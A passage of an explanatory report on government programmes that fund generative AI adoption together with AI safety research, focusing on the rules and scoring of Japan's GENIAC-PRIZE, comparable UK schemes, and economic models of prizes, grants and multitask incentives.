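# Government programmes that fund generative AI adoption and AI safety research together

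## What the programmes are and why governments pair the two goals

In May 2025 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and its funding agency, the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), offered about 800 million yen (a little over $5 million) in prizes for work on generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images, sound, code or actions on request. NEDO's leaflet for the contest, *GENIAC-PRIZE*, lists four themes. Three are about products for factories, call centres and patent examiners. NEDO set aside 220 million yen for the remaining theme, to reward entrants who could identify a risk of generative AI and demonstrate a way to reduce it.

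Several other governments also pay companies and universities to put generative AI into regular use, called "adoption" here and "social implementation" in Japanese documents. In the same programme, or under the same policy, they fund safety research, meaning work to find, measure or reduce harm from AI systems. The United Kingdom, Singapore, the United States, Canada, India, South Korea and France all have schemes worth comparing with Japan's. These schemes differ widely in how they distribute money and what they count as safety. Both differences bear on the main question for taxpayers, which is whether the money produced any safety work that would not have happened anyway (economists call this additionality).

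### The instruments

Governments have five main instruments, which differ in when the state pays and who loses money if the work fails.

| Instrument | What the state pays for | When it pays | Who bears the cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | A result, under rules published in advance | After judging | The entrant |
| Grant | A proposal | Before or during the project | Mostly the funder |
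| Subsidised compute | Some or all of the processing power a developer needs | Around the time of use | Funder and developer, according to their shares |
| Paired testing | A match between a company with a working AI product and a specialist tester | During the test, if at all | Mostly the company, which may learn something unwelcome |
| Public purchasing | A product or prototype for the state's own use | On delivery, or partly upfront | The supplier if payment waits for delivery, the state if it does not |

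A prize costs the state little when nobody succeeds. NEDO ruled out payment in its safety theme for ideas alone and for entries that scored below the required standard. The contest opened on 9 May 2025 and the main payments were scheduled for around May 2026, so entrants could have to cover their own costs for a year. This suits organisations with cash in hand and those already building the product for other reasons. The second group is the most likely to have done the work without the prize.

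A grant puts the risk of failure on the funder rather than the researcher. The Alignment Project, a research fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, offers researchers up to £1 million each. A grant could support a mathematician with an unproven idea and nothing to sell, who could hardly work for a year on the chance of a prize. But the funder must choose between proposals before anyone knows which will succeed.

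Subsidised compute works more like cost-sharing. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models, and it is a major expense for anyone building a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which others build products. GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, is the wider METI programme to which the prize belongs, and it began by helping with this expense. According to a METI official, Tsuruoka (2025), in *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ* ("Securing Japan's AI industrial competitiveness and AI safety"), small firms and startups received a fixed sum in the first round, while large firms received half their costs. Later, the rates were two-thirds for small firms and startups and half for large firms. METI had earmarked 8.4 billion yen for compute at the start, according to MLex's *Japanese AI startups chosen by METI to develop domestic generative AI* (2024). That is roughly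 ten times the whole 2025 prize fund and nearly forty times its safety portion.

Paired testing can be done with little public money. A public body introduces a company that already runs an AI product to a specialist who can test it. The company gets assurance, meaning testing and documentation that give a buyer or regulator grounds to trust the product.

Public purchasing makes the state an early customer. The UK government's press release *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (31 August 2026) describes a scheme for technology that is past the research stage but not yet ready for wide use. Small firms often lack the reserves to wait to be paid, so the scheme allows upfront payment where appropriate. This moves some of the risk of failure onto the state. The firms keep the intellectual property they create.

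Governments mix these instruments freely. Slides on the website of Japan's agriculture ministry, MAFF, show GENIAC using partial subsidies for model development, fixed subsidies for data collection, commissioned work on preparing data for AI, and the prize contest. Knowing only that GENIAC funded a project, one therefore can't tell much about who took the risk.

### Three things called safety

Programmes use the word "safety" for at least three kinds of work, and money for one may do nothing for the others.

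Much of the safety research concerns making products reliable and lawful. NEDO's 2025 safety call named risks including hallucination (plausible but false statements by a model), biased or discriminatory output, decisions that nobody can explain, and infringement of intellectual property. Customers will often notice these faults, so vendors have some commercial reason to fix them without public help.

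Security against attack is a separate matter because it involves someone deliberately trying to cause harm. NEDO's call also covered data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. One of the four challenges in Britain's purchasing scheme is for tools to test the security and resilience of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. British ministers use the word "security" more broadly, to include protecting the public from people who use a sound model to do harm. When the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gave as examples the development of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

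Safety research also includes alignment, which tries to make models pursue what their developers and users intend, so that people do not lose control of them. The Alignment Project funds this work. The institute argues that without progress in the field, people may be unable to fully understand or control future systems. A customer choosing office software this year has little reason to pay extra for that research, even if much may depend on it later.

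These categories overlap. An agent that breaks into a computer is both a security problem and an alignment problem. But the differences matter when comparing countries' spending on "AI safety", because the totals would cover different things. Bias is a standard example of a safety risk in NEDO's call, while the British government said in 2025 that its renamed institute would not focus on bias.

### Why attach safety to adoption

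Governments and researchers offer four main reasons for pairing the two goals, though some are reasons to fund safety research whether or not it is paired with adoption. Each is a claim about how firms, users or legislatures behave, and could be wrong.

The economic claim is that firms, left alone, underfund safety, for two reasons that people often conflate. First, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers have weaker incentives to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many of the harms fall on third parties, such as people depicted in AI-generated intimate images without their consent. A firm that spends heavily on prevention may also lose ground to a faster rival. Second, exploratory research has large upfront costs, and competitors can use much of what it finds. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that this kind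 of safety research is therefore probably undersupplied, which is the standard argument for public grants.

Most of this is theory. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and relied on economic principles and evidence from other fields. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, has since built a game-theoretic model in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. The provider may underinvest in safety because it does not receive the full value of what it spends. The competing firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, but that may still be too little to make their products safe enough for the public. This suggests that the shortfall may be worse among the makers of underlying models than among the firms that sell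 applications, and a programme that pays mainly for safer applications could miss it.

A bigger gap in the argument is that underfunding is a reason to pay for safety research, but not a reason to combine that funding with money for adoption. A separate safety fund would address underfunding just as well. So might compulsory insurance, which the paper on insurance proposes as another way to make the industry pay for shared research.

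Ministers often argue that safety work supports adoption by building trust. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, a press release of April 2023, the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that safe and reliable systems would give the public and business the trust they needed to adopt AI with confidence. NEDO likewise said its safety theme was meant to lower the risks of generative AI and raise its acceptance in Japan, and so promote its use. Tsuruoka's slides justify Japan's AI law by noting that the country is behind in developing and using AI and that many of its citizens are uneasy about it.

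Safety research can increase adoption through trust only if it makes people trust AI more and that trust leads them to use it more. Neither is obvious. Few users will ever hear about a better guardrail, the software that checks what goes into or comes out of a model and blocks what is not allowed. A reassuring certificate might raise trust without making anything safer. If trust is the goal, visible safety work is more useful to the funder than obscure safety work, and alignment research is among the least visible.

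A more practical argument is that deployment shows which risks are real. NEDO observed in its call that there was no shared international understanding of which specific risks arise when people use generative AI in different settings, so it asked entrants to identify the risk as well as the remedy. The argument is persuasive for everyday faults, because a call centre can discover mistakes within a week that a laboratory might not think to look for. It is much less persuasive for rare and severe failures, because research on loss of control aims to avoid learning about it from a live system. Deployment also creates some of the risk that the programme then pays to study.

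The last reason is political. A safety budget may pass more easily as part of a growth budget, though officials seldom say so outright and one has to infer it from how they present the two goals. In the UK government's *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), Peter Kyle, Donelan's successor from another party, explained the renamed institute to a parliamentary committee by saying that Britain could not seize AI's opportunities unless it mitigated the risks. That September, the science and technology department (DSIT) set out support for a profession of AI assurance specialists in a press release titled *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* (2025). These examples are consistent with the political explanation but cannot prove it, because nobody can observe the budget that safety research would have won on its own.

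### From 2023 to 2026

Britain's pairing dates from April 2023, when the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Ministers wanted the taskforce to spread the use of foundation models through the economy and to make them safe and reliable. They planned to spend the money on infrastructure and purchases for public services. This was in addition to around £900 million for compute. In November 2023 the government set up the AI Safety Institute, the first publicly backed body of its kind in the world, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*.

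Japan first pursued the two goals separately. METI's *GENIAC to be Launched as a Project for Enhancing Japan's Capability* (2 February 2024) covers compute, networking among developers and publicity abroad, but includes no safety aim. That same month, the government opened its AI Safety Institute inside a different public agency. National research institutes also worked on safety. Tsuruoka describes a programme at one of them to build evaluation tools for models, data and robots. GENIAC did not offer money for safety until its prize of May 2025.

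The Alignment Project also dates from 2025. On 20 February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the project's first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. The fund stood at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and ministers presented it as a way to encourage public confidence in AI. On 24 March, the Japanese organisers held the award ceremony listed in NEDO's *GENIAC PRIZE* programme.

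The next Japanese contest followed on 29 May. METI's *GENIAC-PRIZE 2026 to be Launched as an AI Contest* (2026) announces up to 630 million yen in prizes and a further 400 million yen of compute for two themes: AI to relieve shortages of essential workers, and student teams building open models for robots and other physical machines. The growth budget may have made it easier to include a safety theme in the first edition, but neither theme in the second is about safety.

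In Britain, by contrast, most of the money is for security. On 24 October 2026 HM Treasury announced a package that Collins (2026), in *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, put at around £600 million. The Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four security items worth £415 million in total, and argues that they will "help drive adoption across businesses and public services". Of that, £120 million is for the AI Security Institute, which tests and studies AI systems. The other £295 million is for defences against biological and cyber threats, and much of it will also fund AI adoption, through a laboratory that uses AI to detect pathogens, AI agents for cyber defence, and a centre that uses AI tools to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

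## What economic theory says about paying for two goals at once

When a government pays for adoption and safety together, it can measure adoption far more easily than safety. An official can check how many call centres use a product, but nobody has an equally good count of the harms a product did not cause. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of what happens when someone has two jobs and whoever is paying can measure only one well.

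Holmstrom and Milgrom's opening example is a school system that ties teachers' pay to pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but largely miss curiosity and creative thinking. A bonus makes teachers work harder on basic skills, and they take some of the extra time from everything else. Opponents of such bonuses argued for a flat salary instead, and Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents can be right.

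### One firm with two jobs

Now put an AI company in the teacher's place. It spends effort d on deployment and s on safety. It gains b_d for each unit of deployment effort and b_s for each unit of safety effort. These rewards cover everything the firm stands to gain, so they include sales and reputation as well as subsidies and prizes. A simple version of the model gives the firm this cost:

cost = ½(d² + s²) + k·d·s

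The squared terms mean that each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. The number k, here between 0 and 1, measures how much the two jobs interfere with each other. If k is 0, they don't interfere at all. If k is close to 1, almost every hour spent on one job is an hour lost to the other, perhaps because both need the same engineers.

The firm adds effort to each job until the reward for one more unit equals its cost:

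b_d = d + k·s

b_s = s + k·d

The safety equation contains d, because a firm that is busy deploying finds it more expensive to do safety work too. Substituting d = b_d − k·s into it gives:

s = (b_s − k·b_d)/(1 − k²)

The reward for deployment, b_d, has a minus sign in front of it, so raising it reduces safety effort. Suppose k = 0.5 and the reward for safety, b_s, stays at 1. The firm supplies 0.67 units of safety effort when b_d is 1, 0.33 when b_d is 1.5, and none when b_d reaches 2. Safety effort falls because deployment has become more rewarding, even though the reward for safety has not changed. Subsidised compute would lower the firm's costs rather than raise its rewards, and a race between rival firms could raise b_d without any public money.

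To keep safety effort at 0.67 while b_d rises from 1 to 1.5, the government would have to raise b_s from 1 to 1.25. In general, each extra yen of reward for deployment requires k more yen of reward for safety. A safety budget attached to an adoption programme may therefore only offset the safety effort lost to the rest of the programme. It is impossible to say whether NEDO's 220 million yen was enough to do even that, because nobody has measured k.

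The government also has to decide how strongly to reward something it measures badly. If pay depends on a noisy score, the recipient will want compensation for the risk. Where the two jobs don't interact, Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the best reward is B/(1 + r·c·σ²), where B is the value of one more unit of effort to the payer, r is the recipient's dislike of risk, c is how quickly costs rise with effort, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. If r and c both equal 1, the best reward is B for a perfect measure and B/4 for a measure with an error variance of 3.

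If the government can't measure safety at all, it can't pay for it by results, and its only lever is the payment for deployment. With the cost function above and a perfect measure of deployment, their formula reduces to:

best payment for deployment = B_d − k·B_s

B_d and B_s are the public benefits of one more unit of deployment and safety effort, respectively, beyond what the firm gains for itself. Suppose k is 0.5. If B_d and B_s are equal, the government should subsidise deployment at half its public benefit. If B_s is twice B_d, the government should pay nothing for deployment, and if B_s is higher still, it should tax deployment. This assumes the firm has its own reasons to do some safety work.

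Holmstrom and Milgrom's extreme case is a builder renovating a house. The owner can see whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, and the job is worthless without that attention. If all the time spent on one is taken from the other, the best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality. The builder still works because the model assumes people will do a certain amount without extra pay. A university laboratory probably fits that assumption better than a company with impatient investors.

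Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the model also fits how fast-food chains pay people. Franchisees kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant loses part of its future value, while a salaried manager loses much less, so the chain can safely offer franchisees strong rewards for sales. By the same logic, adoption subsidies should do less harm to safety when the companies receiving them will have to pay for later accidents.

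### When safety work makes deployment cheaper

k can also be negative, which means that safety and deployment support each other instead of competing as they have so far. A bank may approve a chatbot sooner if the vendor has already tested it for false answers, and the vendor may use the same tests to improve the product. With k = −0.5, raising the reward for deployment also raises safety effort. Even if b_s were zero, the firm would supply 0.67 units of safety work at b_d = 1.

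The best theoretical case for funding AI adoption and safety research together is that the firm's own costs for the two jobs can overlap. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, one job helps the other only through such an overlap. This case is narrower than ministers' speeches suggest, because their argument about trust concerns what the public gains from the two jobs.

The sign of k probably depends on the kind of safety work. It may be negative for fixing faults that customers notice and positive for alignment research, which competes with product development for scarce researchers and compute. Adoption money could therefore increase a firm's total spending on safety while drawing researchers away from alignment, and a programme that reported only the total would not show this shift.

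### Paying different organisations

The government can also avoid the conflict by giving the two jobs to different organisations. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer who can divide tasks between two identical workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the hard-to-measure tasks to the other. The employer should then reward the measurable work more strongly. A firm that does only safety work has no deployment work competing for its effort, so in the simple version of the model its effort equals b_s regardless of b_d.

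| Reward for deployment (b_d) | Safety effort, jobs compete (k = 0.5) | Safety effort, jobs help each other (k = −0.5) | Safety effort, separate safety firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.67 | 1 |

*The reward for safety (b_s) is 1 throughout.*

There are limits to separating adoption from safety work, and Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that their model overstates how freely work can be divided. An outside specialist can test a chatbot, but only a company with access to the underlying model can retrain it. Separate organisations may also hire from the same small pool of engineers, in which case a large adoption programme would push up wages and make safety work more expensive, even for a laboratory that never deploys anything. A contest with separate themes for adoption and safety separates the jobs only if different organisations enter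 each theme.

Rules are another option. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that employers restrict what staff may do when they can't measure performance well enough to reward it, which is why offices ban personal phone calls but rarely ration them. A government could likewise refuse adoption money to any firm that releases a product without outside testing. But officials can check whether a test took place much more easily than whether it was any good, so some firms would presumably buy the cheapest test available.

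### When a prize beats a grant

The multitask model helps a government decide how strongly to reward results, but not whether to pay before or after the work. That choice depends largely on whether researchers know more than the government about a project's costs and benefits. *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) compared patents, prizes and research contracts, and Williams, in *Innovation inducement prizes*, describes it as perhaps the first formal analysis of this difference in knowledge. If both sides know the same things, the government does better to pay directly than to grant a patent, which raises prices for users. If researchers know more, patents may be better, because firms will drop projects that they expect to fail in the market.

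Patents are a weak incentive for much safety research because many of the people the research protects never buy the product. The alternatives are prizes and grants. *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement* (Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot, 2011) argues that a prize suits a sponsor that knows what it wants but not how to get it, since the sponsor can define success and let entrants work out how to achieve it. A grant suits a sponsor that has a looser goal and is willing to cover the costs while researchers propose their own questions. A sponsor that already knows how to get what it wants can buy the product.

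A prize replaces uncertain sales with a known reward, but it works only for entrants who can finance themselves until the judging.

Brennan and colleagues' model also shows when a prize is wasted. Let T be the probability that a developer would have done the desired work anyway, and G the sponsor's gain when the developer does this work instead of its next-best project. Leaving aside the cost of the risk that the sponsor takes on, a prize P is worth offering only if:

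(1 − T)·G > P

If the developer had an 80% chance of doing the work anyway, the additionality formula justifies a prize of 70 million yen only when G is above 350 million yen. If the developer was certain to do the work, no prize is worth paying.

An American refrigerator prize shows what can happen when a sponsor ties one payment to two goals. In 1992 a group of electricity companies offered $30 million for an energy-efficient model, with most of the money dependent on sales. Whirlpool won on the technical specifications. *Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) reports that it sold only about 200,000 of the 250,000 units required, and the sponsors didn't pay. Williams sees some merit in the sales test because it kept the money from going to a product that consumers did not want. The same rule would be perverse for safety, because if public money is needed because customers undervalue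 safety, their purchases are a poor test of which safety work deserves it.

Grants have the opposite weakness, because researchers receive the money whether or not they do the work. Maurer and Scotchmer argue that researchers still have a reason to do it, because the funder can refuse their next application. Suppose a project costs c, the researcher has λ fundable ideas a year, and r is the annual rate at which the researcher discounts future money. Doing the work pays only if the grant is at least c(1 + r/λ). At a discount rate of 10%, a researcher with one fundable idea every two years needs a grant of 1.2 times the project's cost, and a researcher with one every ten years needs twice the cost. The threat of refusal works only if the researcher expects the funder to be there next time, so a one-off grant programme has to rely on professional pride or the researcher's reputation with other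 funders.

### What entrants spend, and who stays out

Economists usually analyse contests with a model named after Gordon Tullock, in which each entrant's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. If one entrant spends x and its rivals together spend Y, it expects to gain V·x/(x + Y) − x from a prize worth V. It keeps spending until another yen adds exactly one yen to its expected winnings, which happens when V·Y/(x + Y)² = 1. With n equal entrants, Y is (n − 1)·x, and so:

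x = V(n − 1)/n²

If ten equal entrants compete for a prize of 70 million yen, each spends 70 × 9/100 = 6.3 million yen, and together they spend 63 million. Each has a one-in-ten chance of winning, worth 7 million yen on average, and so expects a profit of 0.7 million. The sponsor therefore attracts slightly less private spending than it pays out, which is a modest return for a funding method that supporters often praise for attracting private money.

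Real entrants often spend more than the model predicts. Dickson notes that this is routine in laboratory versions of the contest. Overconfidence is one possible reason. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Sekeris, 2025) shows that it attracts more entrants and can push total spending above the value of the prize. Entrants may also value more than the prize money. Maurer and Scotchmer report that the teams competing for the 1927 prize for a non-stop flight from New York to Paris spent about $400,000, many times the prize. Charles Lindbergh won with a flight that cost $25,000. If winning the 70-million-yen contest also brought 70 million yen in profitable sales, the model would double each entrant's spending to 12.6 million yen.

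Whether all this spending is wasteful depends on how different the entries are. If ten firms build much the same guardrail, the sponsor gets one useful product and nine near-duplicates. If they try ten unrelated methods, each with an 80% chance of failure, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A prize organiser has little control over how varied the entries are. A grant funder can choose ten different methods, move money towards the promising ones, and require researchers to share failures, which competitors have good reason to hide.

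The organiser also cannot count on getting the best entrants. Maurer and Scotchmer imagine a prize of $100 and two firms, one able to do the work for $60 and the other for $70. If both entered with an even chance of winning, each could expect $50 on average, which is less than either firm's costs. Only one will therefore enter, and it could be the more expensive one.

*Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests (2026)* sets out the general version of Tullock's model, in which weaker contestants may do best to spend nothing. In the example, ten equal entrants spend a total of 63 million yen competing for a 70-million-yen prize, so the first yen of effort by an eleventh would add about 1.11 yen to its expected winnings. A startup whose costs are more than about 11% above its rivals' would therefore do better to stay out. Borrowing for a year while it waits for the judges' decision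 could be enough to keep it out, even if it has the better idea.

Dividing the prize differently doesn't easily solve this. *The optimal prize structure of symmetric Tullock contests* finds that a winner-takes-all award is usually best when entrants are equal. Part-payment in advance is more promising. In the 1970s the US Air Force paid two rival companies to build prototype fighters and then held a flight competition, which led to the F-16 and F-18. The Air Force deliberately paid for duplicate work so that the companies would compete. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, likewise conclude that a mixture of fixed payments and prizes is best when firms differ in efficiency and the sponsor cares how fast they work. A sponsor that wants an invention put to use may also need two instruments. Che, Iossa and Rey, in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, combine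 a cash prize for the idea with a contract to implement it.

### Prizes for something nobody can measure

A prize needs clear conditions for winning, and safety goals often lack them. Brennan and colleagues argue that without such conditions, entrants can't know what they have to achieve and may end up in court over who won. NEDO asked entrants to identify a risk as well as reduce it, which left part of the goal open. Brennan and colleagues' reasoning suggests that a grant would suit such a goal better than a prize.

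A sponsor can run a prize without a measurable target by promising to give the money to whichever entry it likes best, as the organisers of air races did before the Second World War. Since it must pay somebody, it gains nothing by pretending that the best entry is poor. However, it must pay even when every entry is poor. NEDO's minimum standard protected taxpayers from this, but such a standard again lets the sponsor avoid paying by pretending that the entries are poor. Gallini and Scotchmer raised this problem about proposed vaccine prizes, where a sponsor could easily find reasons not to pay. Entrants who fear this will spend less or not enter.

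A sponsor can sometimes measure a system's safety by paying people to break it. Maurer and Scotchmer describe a $250,000 prize that the encryption company RSA offered to anyone who could factor a particular 2,048-bit number. The security of RSA's product rested on the difficulty of such problems, so the company preferred that nobody claim the money. Prizes are well suited to finding security flaws because the organiser can verify a successful attack at once. An unclaimed prize is weaker evidence, because experts may have decided that it was too small to bother with. No comparable challenge could settle whether a future model will pursue what its developers intend.

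### Predictions for the programmes

Economists have had few chances to check these models against real prizes, and Williams found very little research that credibly estimates what would have happened without a prize. The national programmes provide some tests of the models.

Under the multitask model, a company that takes adoption money should do more of the safety work that customers notice and less of the work they don't. Fewer product errors alongside a shrinking alignment team would fit this prediction. Growth in both kinds of safety work would suggest that they compete less than the model assumes, or that the company had staff to spare. Specialist testers and universities with no product to sell should be much less affected, unless adoption programmes push up their wage bills.

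If the theory is right, most winners of prize contests should be organisations that already had cash and a product under way. The dates when winners began work would be good evidence for or against this. Universities and young firms should do better where the organiser pays something in advance. When a theme has an open goal, entries should cluster around risks that are easy to demonstrate to judges. If entrants instead bring convincing evidence of risks the organisers had not thought of, prizes are better at finding new risks than the theory implies.

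Themes should also compete with each other for entrants. In the contest model, each of n equal entrants to a theme expects a profit of V/n², where V is the value of winning. Firms that can enter only one theme will therefore spread out until the expected profit is the same in every theme. If winning an adoption theme is worth four times as much as winning a safety theme, counting future sales, the adoption theme should attract about twice as many entrants.

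Researchers should do better work on a grant when they expect another round of funding. A fund that closes after a single competition gives up its main way of influencing the researchers it pays.

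## How Japan's GENIAC-PRIZE set its rules and scored entries

On 9 May 2025 NEDO published separate calls for industrial adoption, patent examination and safety. Their scoring rules have little in common. For patents, NEDO wrote a formula that gave points for each correct document an AI system found. For safety, it let entrants choose both the danger they would work on and the test of whether they had reduced it.

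NEDO had explained its choice of a prize in a March 2025 briefing for firms that wanted to organise the contest. METI had decided a year earlier to make more use of prizes, setting clear targets and paying for results whatever technique produced them. NEDO's own targets for its prize programme were to attract many entries and to bring entrants together with users so that products or other business followed within two years. A safety entry could help meet both targets even if it didn't reduce any harm.

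NEDO budgeted about 250 million yen for the organiser, which is more than the safety pool. The organiser had to recruit entrants around the country, check judges for conflicts of interest, run the judging and the award ceremony, and promote the results. NEDO's leaflet lists an address at the consultancy BCG for enquiries.

### The three areas

The pools add up to 780 million yen, which NEDO rounded to 800 million in its publicity. Safety received 28% of the total.

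| | Adoption by industry | Patent examination | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 350 million yen | 210 million yen | 220 million yen |
| Main prizes (million yen) | 50, 40 and 30 in each of two themes | 100, 70 and 30 | 70, 50 and 30 |
| Who could enter | Organisations in Japan that would use the AI, alone or with a developer | Companies, universities and other corporate bodies in Japan, with one entry each | Companies, universities and other corporate bodies in Japan, with no limit on entries |
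| Japanese foundation model | Entrants had to build and test with one, but could enter a system without it | Earned extra points | Made no difference |
| What entrants submitted | A proposal and a video, then a public presentation by finalists | A proposal and a working prototype | A proposal and a working product, with an optional earlier round for prototypes |

The adoption area covered two themes: recording the unwritten know-how of skilled factory workers, and making customer support more productive. NEDO wanted the future user to lead, so the application normally had to come from the factory or call centre, though individuals could take part as developers. Judges would mark an entrant down for leaving all the thinking to its supplier.

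According to NEDO's call for the adoption area, every entrant had to build and test an AI agent on a Japanese model from an approved list. Entrants who found that a foreign model worked better could submit an agent built on it, but had to explain why they had rejected the Japanese one. NEDO promised not to add or deduct points for the choice. It gave credit for feedback that would help the makers of Japanese models, and passed that feedback on to them. Even an unsuccessful trial of a Japanese model could therefore help METI build up the domestic industry.

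The rules also defined "Japanese" fairly loosely. The model's maker had to be a company, university or similar body registered in Japan with a development base there, but it could start from a foreign model and train it further.

Judges in the adoption area looked at accuracy, speed and stability, changes in how the user worked, the quality of the trial, and plans to sell the product in Japan and abroad. None of the published criteria covered resistance to attack or harm to third parties. Yet NEDO noted in the same call for entries that worries about hallucination and safety had mostly confined AI in call centres to jobs such as summarising conversations. A company that entered only this area could win money for deployment, but its safety work would earn nothing extra unless it made the product more accurate.

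NEDO also let adoption entrants submit work they had begun before it announced the themes. In the safety area, it accepted existing prototypes in the first round and allowed products already on sale. These rules made it easier to attract good entries quickly, but they did not screen out work that would have happened anyway.

### Name a risk, then reduce it

Safety entrants had to identify a risk and propose a remedy, and NEDO preferred entries that also proposed a numerical way to assess each. Its examples of suitable work included tools to detect AI-generated content and safety benchmarks, but the list was not exhaustive.

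The theme covered all three kinds of safety research described earlier. In practice, the requirement for a working product by December favoured work on product reliability and security, because a team with a new theorem about alignment would have had little to demonstrate.

Entrants could first submit a prototype to a trial round, which closed at the end of July. The prototype only had to show that the idea might work. Judges paid most attention to whether the risk was real and serious, whether the technology suited it, and whether the entrant had set a sensible target and a sound way to measure progress towards it. They also considered novelty and how much the entrant would publish.

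NEDO offered at least 5 million yen (roughly $33,000) to each entrant that did well. The winners had to enter the final with the same project or, in principle, repay everything. According to Tsuruoka, NEDO announced the trial results on 9 October, about 11 weeks before the final's deadline. NEDO's list of awards shows that one of the eight successful entrants chose not to continue and received nothing.

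The trial round partly addresses the complaint that prizes exclude people who can't afford to wait for payment. A small firm could get some money and an outside opinion before it finished its product. But it still had to pay for its own prototype, and 5 million yen would not fund a team for long.

The repayment rule also gave trial winners a reason to finish. For a firm with a one-in-ten chance of the 30-million-yen third prize and no chance of any other, entering the final is worth 3 million yen in expected winnings, plus the 5 million it gets to keep. The firm should therefore carry on if finishing the product will cost less than 8 million. But NEDO's call contains no penalty for a trial winner whose final entry scores badly, so a firm that had lost interest could submit something minimal and keep the money.

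Entrants could enter the final without taking part in the trial, but the final had a higher standard. They had to show that their technology reduced the risk, using their own evaluation method, and the judges would assess both the method and the result. Entrants also had to explain what their technology failed to fix and any new risks it created. This is a good rule for a safety contest because a guardrail, for example, can block harmless requests along with harmful ones.

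The final also required a live demonstration in which judges could operate the product or tell the entrant what to do with it. Any technically qualified person, including NEDO's staff and the judges, had to be able to test the product during the judging period. NEDO published the specifications of the computers it would use, an ordinary Windows laptop and a more powerful Mac, so most entrants with large models would presumably have had to run them elsewhere and give the judges access through a browser.

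NEDO named eight judges. One was a researcher at Japan's AI Safety Institute, two worked at the National Institute of Informatics, and one headed a research department at AIST, a national institute for industrial technology. The others were a professor of information security, a lawyer, and two executives responsible for AI, one at the software company Adsol-Nissin and one at the advertising group Hakuhodo DY. This panel had much more safety experience than the adoption judges, who included two managers from the chipmaker Nvidia but nobody from the AI Safety Institute.

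In the final, the judges were to give particular weight to effectiveness and public benefit. Public benefit included openness and the likely effect on people's lives. NEDO did not publish the points for each criterion, so an entrant could not tell how far novelty would make up for a weak test result.

NEDO planned to publish safety entries in full, in principle, but only a summary of each adoption and patent entry. Safety entrants could ask to keep part of their entry private, for instance to protect their business, but they had to give reasons, and disclosure would still count in their score.

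Encouraging openness was a sensible attempt to stop competitors from hiding what they learned, and it shifted some of the reward towards work that other people could use. But openness can also help attackers. IPconnect, which built a system to check AI-generated images for copyright risks, planned to publish its account of the risks but withhold its methods for catching evasive prompts. Its reason, according to NEDO's *本事業の提案内容* ("Proposals to this programme"), a collection of the entrants' own summaries, was to prevent misuse. The security firm Layer 8 planned to publish the weaknesses its AI had exploited but keep its model and code secret. Judges had to decide whether such secrecy protected the public or the company, though it could easily do both.

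### Safety in the service of adoption

NEDO wanted the safety theme to reduce the risks of generative AI and make society more aware of them. It expected both to help generative AI become more widely accepted and used, which was its broader aim. METI described the whole contest in similar terms in a notice that a trade body sent to its members, JJA's *生成 AI の利活用促進「GENIAC-PRIZE」開始について* (2025) ("On the launch of GENIAC-PRIZE to promote the use of generative AI"). METI wrote that Japan had already developed a range of generative AI and now needed to promote development and use together.

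Telling people about new risks may make them less willing to accept AI, especially if the danger is easy to picture and the remedy is technical. NEDO had no criterion for whether an entry made people more willing to use AI, so the contest could not show whether it had that effect.

Several entrants nevertheless presented greater use of AI as a benefit of their safety work. The cybersecurity company Trend Micro argued that its protections would speed up the use of AI in daily life. RAYVEN, which makes software to control AI agents' access to other programs, warned that security failures could lead companies to ban AI and hold back innovation in Japan. AIR, an AI consultancy, listed excessive precautions as a danger because they could discourage firms from using generative AI. These arguments may be right, but they also closely match what the funder had said it wanted. An entrant whose technology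 mainly gave people reasons to use AI less would have found it harder to make such a case.

### The patent formula

NEDO chose patent examination as a model for government work in which officials search a large collection of documents, analyse what they find and make a decision. Patent examiners face about 300,000 newly published patent documents a year. An application's numbered claims define what the applicant wants to protect, and claim 1 is usually the broadest. The examiner looks for earlier documents that show the invention isn't new or that an expert could easily have thought of it.

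In NEDO's example, claim 1 covers a chair, claim 2 adds armrests and claim 3 adds a massager. An earlier document describing such a chair rules out claim 1. Documents about sofa armrests and massagers can then be combined with that document to argue that claims 2 and 3 are obvious.

For each test application, NEDO had an answer key with one main document and two to four supporting documents. The main document matched at least claim 1, and the supporting documents covered the features added later. From June 2025, NEDO offered entrants about four million patent documents but didn't reveal which applications it would use in the test. Some answers could also come from the internet. Each entrant had to keep its prototype available for five working days between January and March 2026 so that about ten staff and judges could use it.

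When a prototype found the main document and at least one supporting document, NEDO calculated its basic search score as follows:
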